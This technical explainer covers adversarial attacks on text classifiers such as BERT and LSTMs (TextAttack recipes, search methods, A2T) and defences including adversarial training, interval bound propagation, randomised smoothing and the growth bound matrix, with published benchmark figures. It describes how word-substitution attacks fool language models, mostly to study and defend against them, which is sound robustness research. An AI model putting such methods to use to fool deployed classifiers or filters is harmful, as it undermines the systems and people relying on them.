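The original command for adversarial training was `textattack train --attack`, followed by the name of a recipe. The library trains the model on clean text for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data. It then attacks every training text, replaces the originals with the altered versions, and periodically repeats the attack on the current model. In the 2020 experiments, this could make a model much more robust to the attack used in training. Version 0.3.0 added a `Trainer` class that lets users train their own model from a Python program. Its settings include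 the number of clean epochs, how often to repeat the attack, how many adversarial examples to make, and a limit on queries per text.

Version 0.3.10 extended augmentation to prompts for large language models. The user gives the library a prompt, an augmenter and a language model, and gets back several altered prompts with the model's answer to each. In the example by Morris and colleagues, the prompt asks whether "This movie is great!" is positive or negative. The augmenter changes "movie" to "film", or "great" to "fabulous" or "wonderful", and a small Google model answers "positive" every time. This tests whether the model answers consistently, but it is a much weaker test than an attack because it doesn't search for a wording that makes the model fail.

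### Which search method works best?

Papers on new attacks often introduced a new search method together with new substitutes or looser constraints, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) used TextAttack to vary only the search method.

The experiments used three search spaces, each combining a source of substitute words with a set of constraints. The substitutes came from a counter-fitted embedding, HowNet or WordNet. All three spaces required matching parts of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9 between the altered text and the original, though the measure of similarity varied. The embedding space also required a similarity of 0.9 between each word and its substitute. The attacks targeted BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. This gave 15 combinations of model, dataset and search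 space, with 500 or 1,000 texts in each.

These are some of the results for BERT on Yelp, with the attack success rate followed by the average number of queries per successful attack:

| Search method | Embedding | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% / 61 | 72.3% / 279 | 53.9% / 118 |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 33.7% / 189 | 91.9% / 364 | 54.3% / 238 |
| Ranked greedy, by PWWS score | 35.3% / 259 | 95.1% / 1,300 | 58.2% / 395 |
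| Plain greedy | 39.5% / 810 | 93.2% / 3,668 | 63.2% / 1,480 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% / 5,546 | 95.6% / 19,810 | 67.3% / 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6% / 5,098 | 89.3% / 11,015 | 62.1% / 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 96.6% / 62,346 | 74.9% / 28,971 |

Plain greedy search needs more queries than ranked greedy search because it tries every position again after each swap. Doubling a text's length roughly doubles the number of queries for ranked greedy search but quadruples it for plain greedy or beam search.

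Beam search and particle swarm had the highest success rates overall. Excluding one extreme case, particle swarm used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search across the experiments, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average. The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS ranking used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations and was less successful on average.

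For texts of a sentence or two, Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search, which is practical at that length and changes the fewest words. For longer texts they recommend ranked greedy search, which suits adversarial training because training needs many examples quickly, even if the attack fails on some texts. But on the short MR reviews with HowNet substitutes, greedy search with words ranked by deletion succeeded against BERT on only 53.6% of texts, compared with 81.2% for beam search.

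The search space made a bigger difference than the search method. On Yelp, switching from the embedding space to HowNet raised BERT's attack success rate by 42 to 60 percentage points, depending on the search method. Within a single search space, the largest gap between two methods was 24 points. One attack can therefore look far better than another only because it has more substitutes or looser rules, so TextAttack's developers advise users not to compare recipes directly. A fair comparison of two search methods requires the same transformation and constraints for both.

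In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues used the benchmark to test a more elaborate search based on zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs alone. It did not improve attacks with constraints, and it only slightly improved attacks without them, where the search spaces are larger.

### The library in late 2026

Version 0.3.11 of TextAttack came out in August 2026 after a quiet period. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as July 2024, with 72 issues open. Morris and colleagues still describe the library as "alpha", meaning its features and design are unfinished. Their main table now has 21 recipes, up from 16 in the 2020 paper and 19 in TextAttack's project description from June 2024. The two most recent additions are Bad Characters, which makes the hidden edits of Boucher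 and colleagues, and LEAP, a variant of particle swarm optimisation that uses WordNet synonyms.

Most of TextAttack's resources are for English, but its documentation also includes recipes for Chinese, French and Spanish that are not in the main table. For French, the developers adapted PWWS by replacing the English WordNet with a French one and attacked CamemBERT, a French model. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) describes the Chinese tools, which include transformations that replace characters with similarly shaped ones or take substitutes from HowNet or a masked language model. Support for these languages is less polished. For example, the documentation for the Chinese recipe repeats the description of CheckList, an English attack that changes names, numbers and places. For any other language, a user would have to find suitable synonyms, a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder.

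The closest alternative to TextAttack is OpenAttack. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), OpenAttack offers 15 attacks, supports Chinese as well as English, and can run several processes at once. TextAttack now has Chinese recipes and parallel processing too. OpenAttack's remaining advantage is that it includes attacks on whole sentences, while none of the 21 recipes in TextAttack's main table paraphrases a whole sentence. TextFlint, another library for testing robustness, builds its attack recipes on TextAttack, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, so it doesn't replace TextAttack. It adds checks on the quality of the altered texts and a report on the model's robustness.

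TextAttack is still mainly a tool for testing classifiers. Of the 21 recipes, 18 attack classifiers, two attack models that produce text, and Bad Characters can attack either. Many of the models it uses to check altered texts are old, such as the Universal Sentence Encoder from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. Users can write a constraint that uses a newer model, since a constraint only has to return true or false for each altered text. But a new constraint changes the search space, so the attack's success rate can no longer be compared with the published one.

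## How does training on adversarial examples work?

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss on the training texts. A model can do very well on those texts and still fail on altered versions, because the altered versions don't count towards the average. Adversarial training aims to lower the loss on the worst version of each text that an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues express this aim as a minimum over a maximum:

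min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a text and y for its label. S(x) is the set of versions of x the attacker is allowed to make, L is the loss, and E takes the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version with the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average loss low even on those versions.

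Suppose a positive review has two allowed rewordings. The model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original, 0.8 for one rewording and 0.1 for the other. The usual loss, −ln p, is then 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30 respectively. Ordinary training uses the original's loss, 0.11, and changes the model very little. Min-max training uses the largest loss, 2.30, so it changes the model much more, making it more likely to label the misclassified rewording correctly.

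*Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) points out that if the worst loss is close to zero for every text, no allowed change can fool the model. This holds only for changes in the set S(x). The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

With text, training also falls short of the true maximum loss. An attack tests only a tiny fraction of the possible versions, and most attacks stop at the first one that changes the label, even if another would raise the loss further. The loss on the version the attack finds is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss. In the example, an attack that tried only the milder rewording would find a loss of 0.22, and the review would look almost safe.

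### Once, every epoch or every batch

The worst version of a text also depends on the model's current parameters, which change throughout training. An altered review that fools the model at the start may be harmless an hour later, when a different one would fool it. Training programs handle this in three ways:

- **Once:** attack a trained model, add the results to the training data, and train again on the enlarged set.
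- **Every epoch:** attack the current model before each pass through the training data.
- **Every batch:** attack the current model before each update, which usually uses a few dozen texts.

In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared training on adversarial examples made once with training on new ones made for every batch, using news reports from AG News. They used their own Geometry Attack, which uses gradients to choose both the word to replace and the best replacement, and can process many texts at once. It succeeded against BERT on 86.2% of texts without adversarial training, 55.3% after training on examples made once, and 20.7% after training on new examples for every batch. TextFooler's success rate fell from 87.6% to 59.4% and 25.1% with the same two methods.

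Freshness may not explain the whole difference, because a model that gets new examples in every batch also trains on several altered versions of each text, while the other model trains on only one.

In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) likewise blame the weakness of ordinary adversarial training on its fixed training set, since an attacker searches for new examples against the finished model. In their tests, adding TextFooler's examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler attack from 12.4% to only 34.2%.

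Fresh adversarial examples are hard to use in training because they take so long to generate. The Geometry Attack takes 0.44 seconds per AG News text, TextFooler 2.48 and PWWS 6.29. Attacking all 120,000 training texts once would take about 15 hours with the Geometry Attack, 83 hours with TextFooler and 210 hours with PWWS.

Meng and colleagues also examined how adversarial training changes the vectors that BERT turns texts into before classifying them. It reduced the average distance between the vectors of a news report and its adversarial version from 2.4 in the normally trained model to 0.7. The distance between unrelated reports stayed about the same, at 3.9 before and 4.1 after, so the model had learnt to put altered versions close to their originals without moving all texts closer together.

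### A2T, line by line

Yoo and Qi designed A2T, short for "Attacking to Training", to make it practical to generate fresh adversarial examples when training models such as BERT. A2T generates the examples once per epoch, before training on them, so that the attack and the training don't need graphics memory at the same time. Attacks often use large models of their own, such as sentence encoders, which also take up this memory.

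The procedure has these steps:

1. Train the model on clean text for one epoch.
2. Shuffle the training texts and start an empty collection of adversarial examples.
3. Attack the texts in their shuffled order, using the current model. Add each success to the collection with the label of its original, and skip the failures.
4. Stop when the collection is 20% as large as the training set, or when there are no texts left to attack.
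5. Train for one epoch on the original texts and the collection together.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the model has had three adversarial epochs.

The loss combines the two kinds of text:

L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y)

A(θ, x, y) is the altered text that the attack produces, and α sets the weight of the adversarial loss. Yoo and Qi use α = 1, so an adversarial example counts as much as an original. However, an adversarial epoch has five originals for every adversarial example, so only a sixth of its texts are altered. On IMDB, with 20,000 training reviews, each adversarial epoch includes 4,000 altered reviews.

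Yoo and Qi chose 20% based on early trials. When they varied the share from 0% to 100% on IMDB, more adversarial examples did not reliably make BERT more robust, and 20% worked better than the larger shares. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that some altered texts have the wrong label.

The attack follows TextFooler's general plan but saves time in two places.

The first saving is in the ranking of words. TextFooler's ranking by deletion takes more than 200 runs of the model for an average IMDB review. A2T gets the whole ranking from one forward and one backward pass:

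I(x_i) = ‖∇_{e_i} L(θ, x, y)‖₁

Here e_i is the vector for word x_i, and the formula adds up the absolute values of the numbers in its gradient. If a word had a three-number vector with the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), its importance would be 0.8. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages over the pieces.

The second saving is in the similarity check. The Universal Sentence Encoder can take up to 9 gigabytes of graphics memory. A2T replaces it with a version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing. The replacement needs about a tenth of the memory and less computation.

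Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on BERT with 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Attack | Total time | Time per review |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| A2T | 5,988 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The new ranking accounts for about three quarters of the time saved. Even at six seconds each, attacking 4,000 reviews takes 6.7 hours, plus the time spent on reviews where the attack fails. Three adversarial epochs would need at least 20 hours of attacking on the same hardware, although several graphics processors can share the work. Yoo and Qi found that A2T made models more robust to most of the attacks they tried, usually without a loss of clean accuracy.

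### Shifting the word vectors

Training on readable text, or input-space training, is slow because the attack has to search among real words. Embedding-space training avoids the search by changing the word vectors inside the model, which can move by any amount in any direction. The allowed changes are all shifts δ up to a maximum length ε. Training looks for the most damaging shift with projected gradient steps:

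δ ← Π_ε(δ + η · g/‖g‖), where g = ∇_δ L(θ, v + δ, y)

v stands for the original word vectors, and g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Dividing g by its length ‖g‖ leaves only the direction, and η sets how far to move. If the new shift is longer than ε, the projection Π_ε shrinks it to length ε.

For example, a word might have a two-number vector, with a step size of 0.3 and a maximum shift length of 0.5. If the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the first step shifts the vector by (0.18, 0.24). A second step in the same direction brings the total shift to (0.36, 0.48). This has a length of 0.6, so the projection shortens it to (0.30, 0.40). The model then trains on the shifted vector with the original label.

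Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. With K steps and a final pass to update the parameters, training takes about K + 1 times as much compute as usual, or four times as much for three steps. This method needs no synonym list, grammar check or sentence encoder.

Miyato and colleagues took a single step of this kind. Yoo and Qi list three later methods for models like BERT, called FreeLB, SMART and ALUM. FreeLB takes several steps and trains the model to give the correct label for the shifted vectors. SMART and ALUM add a penalty when the model's predictions for the original and shifted vectors differ, and ALUM can also do this during pretraining. Researchers have since used embedding-space training on chat models.

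The shifted vectors usually don't match any word. BERT has vectors for only about 30,000 word pieces, and almost every point in its 768-dimensional vector space lies between them. Training may also miss inputs that people can type, because a real synonym's vector can be more than ε away from the original word's.

The shifts also can't represent added text, since they only alter words already in the input. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training with projected gradient steps did not reliably protect search systems and reward models against inserted content.

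Some embedding-space methods were originally meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Meng and colleagues criticize the FreeLB and ALUM papers for not testing against real attacks on text. Others have since run such tests, and Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list results for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Accuracy under attack is 10.3% with normal training, 26.0% with projected gradient steps, 29.0% with FreeLB and 45.3% with a later version called FreeLB++. Clean accuracy is about a percentage point higher with these methods than with normal training. Training with embedding shifts therefore helps against synonym swaps, but in these tests the models still misclassified more than half of the reviews under attack.

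### Training between the synonyms

An obvious improvement is to allow only shifts that lead towards real synonyms. ASCC, a 2021 method by Dong and colleagues, does this with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a given set of points. For each word, the points are the vectors of the word and its synonyms. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of them:

v′ = Σ w_k · φ(s_k), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1

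φ(s_k) is the vector of synonym s_k. Putting all the weight on one synonym gives that synonym's own vector, so the hull includes every swap on the list. The weights can change gradually, which means that training can use gradients to look for the worst mixture. Most mixtures still match no word, but they lie between words that an attacker might use.

In Bouri and Saoud's tests on IMDB, ASCC raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 2.6% to 75.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.8%. For BERT, they list a much lower accuracy of 19.4% under TextFooler, with a clean accuracy of 87.8%. A likely reason is that TextFooler in its usual form tries 50 synonyms per word, many of which would lie outside the hulls used in training, while the convolutional network's tests allowed only 8 neighbours per word within a set distance.

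### Proving that no swap works

A gradient search through a hull can still miss the worst point, so some methods aim for certified robustness, as Jones and colleagues did for typos. The condition for synonym swaps, as *S-GBT* (2026) states it, is that the prediction stays correct for every combination of words from the synonym lists:

f(x′) = f(x) = y for all x′ in S(x)

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained the first text models with a proof of robustness to a large set of synonym swaps. They let each word change to one of up to 8 near neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. The median IMDB review then has 10^31 possible versions, too many to check one by one, so they calculated an upper bound on the model's loss across all versions. If this bound is low enough, the model labels every version correctly.

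Their method, interval bound propagation, follows ranges of values through the network. Here it is on a network small enough to work by hand. The input is one word, "good", which an attacker may replace with "great" or "decent". The words have these made-up vectors:

- good: (0.6, 0.4)
- great: (0.9, 0.1)
- decent: (0.4, 0.3)

The input is a box defined by the smallest and largest values of each coordinate across the three words. The first coordinate ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4, so the box contains all of them.

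**The linear layer.** Suppose the network has two units, which calculate:

h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1

A unit takes its largest value when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. For h₁ this gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 1.2. Swapping the ends gives the smallest value, 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. h₁ therefore ranges from −0.1 to 1.2, and the same method gives −0.6 to 0.5 for h₂.

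ReLU, a common activation function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to the ends of each range gives the ends of the new range. The ranges become 0 to 1.2 and 0 to 0.5.

Suppose the network outputs the score h₁ − h₂ + 0.6, and a score above zero means "positive". The lowest possible score is 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, so the network labels the text "positive" whichever of the three words it contains.

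The bound of 0.1 is lower than the true minimum of 0.3, which we get by putting the actual words through the network (they score 0.6, 1.8 and 0.3). The bound is lower because it comes from the corner of the box at (0.4, 0.4), where there is no word. If the last constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, although all three words would still get the right label.

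A longer text has one box per word, and a single pass through the network propagates all the ranges together. Jia and colleagues worked out the additional rules needed for LSTMs and attention, the mechanism that lets a model weigh words against each other.

### Training against the bound

On an ordinary model the ranges grow so wide from layer to layer that they prove almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore train the model to keep them narrow, using a weighted sum of the normal loss and the upper bound u on the worst loss:

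(1 − κ) · L + κ · u

On IMDB they raise κ to 0.8. Training starts with each box shrunk to a single point, the original word, and gradually expands it to full size. When they used full-size boxes from the start, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was 5 points lower. The model also learns word vectors that make the boxes around synonyms tighter. Without this, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%.

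These are the results for the convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Training against the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Accuracy under attack can be too high because the attack may miss some weaknesses, and certified accuracy can be too low because the bound is conservative. The true share of reviews that a model classifies correctly under every allowed swap lies between the two. That share is between 74.2% and 75.0% for the model trained against the bound, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the model trained with data augmentation.

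The 35.2% came from data augmentation, which here meant adding four randomly altered versions of each review without looking for versions that fool the model. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of the comparison because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. Training against the bound also had a much smaller advantage over augmentation on short texts. On SNLI pairs, the best model trained against the bound scored 75.0% under attack, compared with 70.8% for the best augmented one.

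Training against the bound took two to four times as long per epoch as normal training. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 89% to 81%. The model reached only 86% on the reviews it had trained on, and making the network larger didn't help. A model trained this way has to give the same answer for every combination of substitutes, and even for combinations of numbers that match no words, so it can make less use of fine distinctions between words. The loss can be greater on tasks with more labels. In Bouri and Saoud's tests on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten categories, this training cut an LSTM's clean accuracy from 74.7% to 54.3%.

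### What the proof covers

Jia and colleagues' guarantee covers only swaps from their synonym lists, not inserted or deleted words, paraphrases, or synonyms missing from the lists. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences rely on the defender knowing the attacker's list, even though an attacker can use any word.

The lists can also allow too many substitutions. They come from the genetic attack's substitutes, and raters in the later study by Morris and colleagues often judged that these changed the meaning. In Jia and colleagues' examples, "bad" becomes "wicked" and "worst" becomes "toughest". A certificate shows that the model gives both versions the same label, whether or not a person would.

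Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours link 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Treating all neighbours as the same word would have made a proof easy, but a model that treated all of these as one word couldn't classify reviews.

Jia and colleagues also deleted words outside the embedding's vocabulary from the reviews. Those words have no neighbours, so the attacker can't change them, and a model could be certified as robust by relying on them alone.

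The models in these experiments were small. Bao and colleagues say that interval methods are hard to adapt to pretrained models such as BERT because the rules depend on the network's structure. Depth is also a problem because each layer can make the ranges wider than necessary. Even the LSTM's certified accuracy was 11 points lower than the convolutional network's.

### Voting over random versions

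Randomised smoothing gives robustness guarantees for large models using only their outputs. SAFER, a 2020 method by Ye, Gong and Liu, makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and averages the classifier's outputs. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the random copies of the new text will be much like those of the original, so the average can change only a little.

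*CluCERT* (2025) shows how to calculate such a limit for a related scheme. The scheme keeps s randomly chosen words from a text of n words and classifies a version rebuilt from those words alone. Suppose an attacker has changed at most d words. If none of them is among the words kept, the rebuilt text is the same as before the attack, and so is the classifier's answer. A changed word is among those kept with a probability of at most:

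Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most Δ.

If a text has 20 words and the scheme keeps 5, changing one word gives Δ = 0.25. If 90% of the votes are for "positive", at least 65% will still be for "positive" after any one-word change, so "positive" keeps its majority. Changing two words gives Δ = 0.45, which could lower the share to 45%, so the majority is no longer guaranteed. *CluCERT* adds a factor for how stable predictions are when the meaning stays the same.

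Keeping fewer words makes Δ smaller, but the classifier then has to judge a review from a few scattered words. In practice, a program estimates the vote shares from a limited number of random copies, so the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong, and every prediction requires running the model many times.

Bao and colleagues report that SAFER lowers BERT's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 91.3% on IMDB and from 86.2% to 79.0% on MR, whose texts are much shorter. The drop is probably larger for short texts because they have fewer other words to make up for a poor substitute.

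Published results for SAFER under TextFooler on IMDB conflict. Bao and colleagues report 88.1% accuracy, while Bouri and Saoud list 9.5%, slightly below the 10.3% for BERT with no defence. The tests must have differed in some important way, and randomness in the classifier's answers could be part of the explanation. TextFooler chooses its swaps by small changes in the model's confidence, and if the classifier draws new synonyms for each query, those changes are partly noise. A high accuracy could then mean that the noise disrupted the search, even if the model was still easy to fool. Both figures measure accuracy against one attack, so neither is a certified accuracy.

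### The growth bound matrix

Bouri and Saoud try to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by limiting how sensitive a network is to its inputs. Their growth bound matrix M has one entry for each pair of an output i and an input j, and the entry is a ceiling on how fast that output can change with that input. If the inputs shift by δ, output i can change by at most:

Σ_j M_ij · |δ_j|

For a row with the entries 0.5 and 2.0, shifts of 0.3 and 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.5 × 0.3 + 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.35. Training adds up all the entries of M and includes the total in the loss as a penalty:

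(1 − β) · L + β · Σ M_ij

The weight β balances accuracy against the penalty. For an LSTM on IMDB, the penalty lowered the total from 96.5 to 45.3. An epoch took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation.

These are Bouri and Saoud's results for a convolutional network:

| Training | Clean, IMDB | Genetic attack, IMDB | Clean, Yahoo! Answers | Genetic attack, Yahoo! Answers |
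|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.7% | 2.6% | 72.6% | 7.2% |
| Interval bound propagation | 81.7% | 76.0% | 63.1% | 54.9% |
| Convex hull (ASCC) | 84.8% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 66.1% |

The growth bound matrix is the only one of the three defences that didn't reduce clean accuracy. But the method is meant to prove robustness, which accuracy under attack can't do. The paper claims a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval bound propagation. The LSTM has the same accuracy and the same lead under the particle swarm attack, so the claimed figure appears to come from an attack. Certifying robustness would require showing, for each review, that the largest change allowed by M is too small to alter the label.

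The paper's most striking result, 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler for a system using BERT, needs the same caution. Bouri and Saoud use BERT to produce word vectors and feed them to a small network. Their formulas for M cover LSTMs, convolutional networks and a newer design called S4, but not BERT. M can therefore limit how much the small network responds to a change in BERT's output, but not how much a synonym swap changes that output.

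## Does training on one attack protect against others?

An attacker can choose an attack that the defender didn't prepare for. To be useful, adversarial training has to work against unseen attacks, which played no part in the training, as well as the seen attack that supplied the training examples. Morris and colleagues ran an early test of this when they introduced TextAttack in 2020. They trained an LSTM on 3,000 sentences from SST-2, then trained other copies on adversarial examples from either DeepWordBug, which edits characters, or TextFooler, which swaps synonyms. These are the copies' accuracies on clean text and under five attacks:

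| Training | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | BAE | Pruthi | HotFlip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 77.30% | 23.46% | 2.23% | 25.51% | 59.01% | 64.57% |
| DeepWordBug, 75 epochs | 73.16% | 44.74% | 13.42% | 32.77% | 58.28% | 66.87% |
| TextFooler, 20 epochs | 61.85% | 40.09% | 29.63% | 39.36% | 52.60% | 55.75% |

Training on TextFooler helped against DeepWordBug almost as much as training on DeepWordBug itself, probably because this LSTM reads whole words, so a misspelt word usually becomes the "unknown word" marker. A typo then has much the same effect as a synonym swap, because both remove the word the model relied on.

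Training on TextFooler made the model harder to fool with the Pruthi attack and HotFlip. Of the texts that each model first labelled correctly, the Pruthi attack succeeded on 23.7% before the training and 15.0% after it, and HotFlip succeeded on 16.5% before and 9.9% after. The trained copy was still less accurate than the original under both attacks, because its accuracy on clean text had fallen by 15 points, which was more than its accuracy fell under either attack.

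Such a trade can be worthless. A model that labels every sentence positive gets about half of SST-2 right, and no attack can change its answers. Under three of the five attacks, it would be more accurate than the LSTM trained on TextFooler.

The training examples probably caused part of the drop in accuracy. TextAttack replaced the original texts with altered ones, and TextFooler's swaps sometimes change the correct label. Typos are less likely to change it, and 75 epochs of training on them lowered clean accuracy by only four points.

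### Training BERT and RoBERTa on A2T

Yoo and Qi ran a larger test with BERT and RoBERTa. They trained both models on A2T, their fast synonym attack, and tested them against five other attacks. One of these, A2T-MLM, differs from A2T only in taking its substitutes from a masked language model. The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after training on A2T:

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
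|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (seen) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
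| Particle swarm with HowNet | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training on one attack made that attack much less successful on every dataset. On IMDB, it also protected well against attacks not used in training, whose success rates fell by 14 to 27 points. On MR and SNLI, most of those attacks' success rates fell by less than five points.

The transfer may be weak partly because A2T has strict rules about which swaps it can make. A2T fooled the normally trained BERT on only 20.9% of MR reviews, while TextFooler fooled it on 91.6%, so training on A2T covers few of the changes that TextFooler can make. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between the two attacks' success rates is about the same on SNLI (44 points) as on IMDB (42 points), but protection transferred much better on IMDB.

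Yoo and Qi also trained both models on A2T-MLM. They compared the two kinds of adversarial training with normal training on two models, four datasets and the four attacks by other researchers, for 64 comparisons in total. In five of these, the attack succeeded more often after adversarial training. The largest increase was on Yelp, where training BERT on A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%.

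Training on one attack can protect much better against another when both get their substitute words from the same source. BAE and A2T-MLM both get substitutes from a masked language model. On SNLI, training BERT on A2T barely affected BAE's success rate, but training on A2T-MLM cut it from 76.7% to 60.9%. A2T-MLM protected better against BAE than A2T did in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. A shared source isn't always enough, though. TextFooler and A2T both use the counter-fitted embedding, but A2T protected better against TextFooler than A2T-MLM did in only four of the eight combinations.

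Some of the protection may come from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi also trained models on back-translated texts and on texts from SSMBA, a method that creates new training examples without attacking a model. On IMDB, SSMBA cut A2T-MLM's success against BERT from 76.6% to 59.6%, slightly more than training on A2T did. SSMBA was less reliable on the much smaller MR dataset, where it made RoBERTa more vulnerable to both A2T and A2T-MLM.

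Training on A2T usually raised clean accuracy slightly. BERT's rose from 93.97% to 94.49% on IMDB. Accuracy fell only on SNLI, by less than half a point for both models. Training on A2T-MLM lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases. On SNLI, for example, BERT's fell from 90.29% to 87.87%. Yoo and Qi attribute the drop to substitutes that change the meaning.

Adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on other datasets, and clean accuracy on the original dataset may not reveal this. BERT trained normally on MR's film reviews labelled 90.60% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 88.45% with A2T training and 85.32% with A2T-MLM training. However, A2T improved accuracy on other datasets in six of the eight cases.

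### Old examples and fresh attacks

Researchers can test a retrained model in two ways. In a replay test, they save the examples that fooled the original model and check how many the retrained model gets right. In a fresh test, they run the attack again on the retrained model to look for new weaknesses.

Yoo and Qi did both with BERT and TextFooler:

| Dataset | Old examples that the A2T-trained model labelled correctly | Fresh attack success, normal training | Fresh attack success, A2T training |
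|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.96% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
| MR | 57.56% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 87.17% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 41.99% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On IMDB, a fresh attack still fooled the retrained model on two thirds of the reviews it had labelled correctly, although the model did very well on the replay test. The contrast is sharper on Yelp, where the retrained model got 87% of the old examples right but a fresh attack succeeded slightly more often than before the training.

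The old examples are easy to correct because an attack usually stops as soon as the model's predicted label changes. Many of them are only narrowly misclassified, and a small change in the model's parameters can be enough to fix the prediction. Even a second BERT, trained normally from a different random start, would probably label many of them correctly, so a replay test should include one for comparison.

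Alzantot and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2018 retraining experiment. Replay tests are still useful for measuring robustness against an attacker who can only reuse old examples, but a spammer who can test messages on the filter can run a new attack.

### Testing defences under the same rules

Studies of defences use different attacks with different rules, so their results are hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences for BERT with the same limits on the attacks. The attacks could try at most 50 substitutes per word and had to keep a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.84 to the original text. They could change up to 30% of the words in AG News texts and 10% in IMDB reviews, which are much longer. The number of queries couldn't exceed 50 times the number of words in the text.

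These are some of the accuracies under attack:

| Training | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial examples added to the data | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
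| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB and FreeLB++ train on shifted word vectors rather than on any of the three attacks. FreeLB++ still had the highest accuracy in the benchmark under all three attacks on IMDB, and under TextFooler and TextBugger on AG News. Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.5% to 95.1% on AG News and from 92.1% to 93.2% on IMDB.

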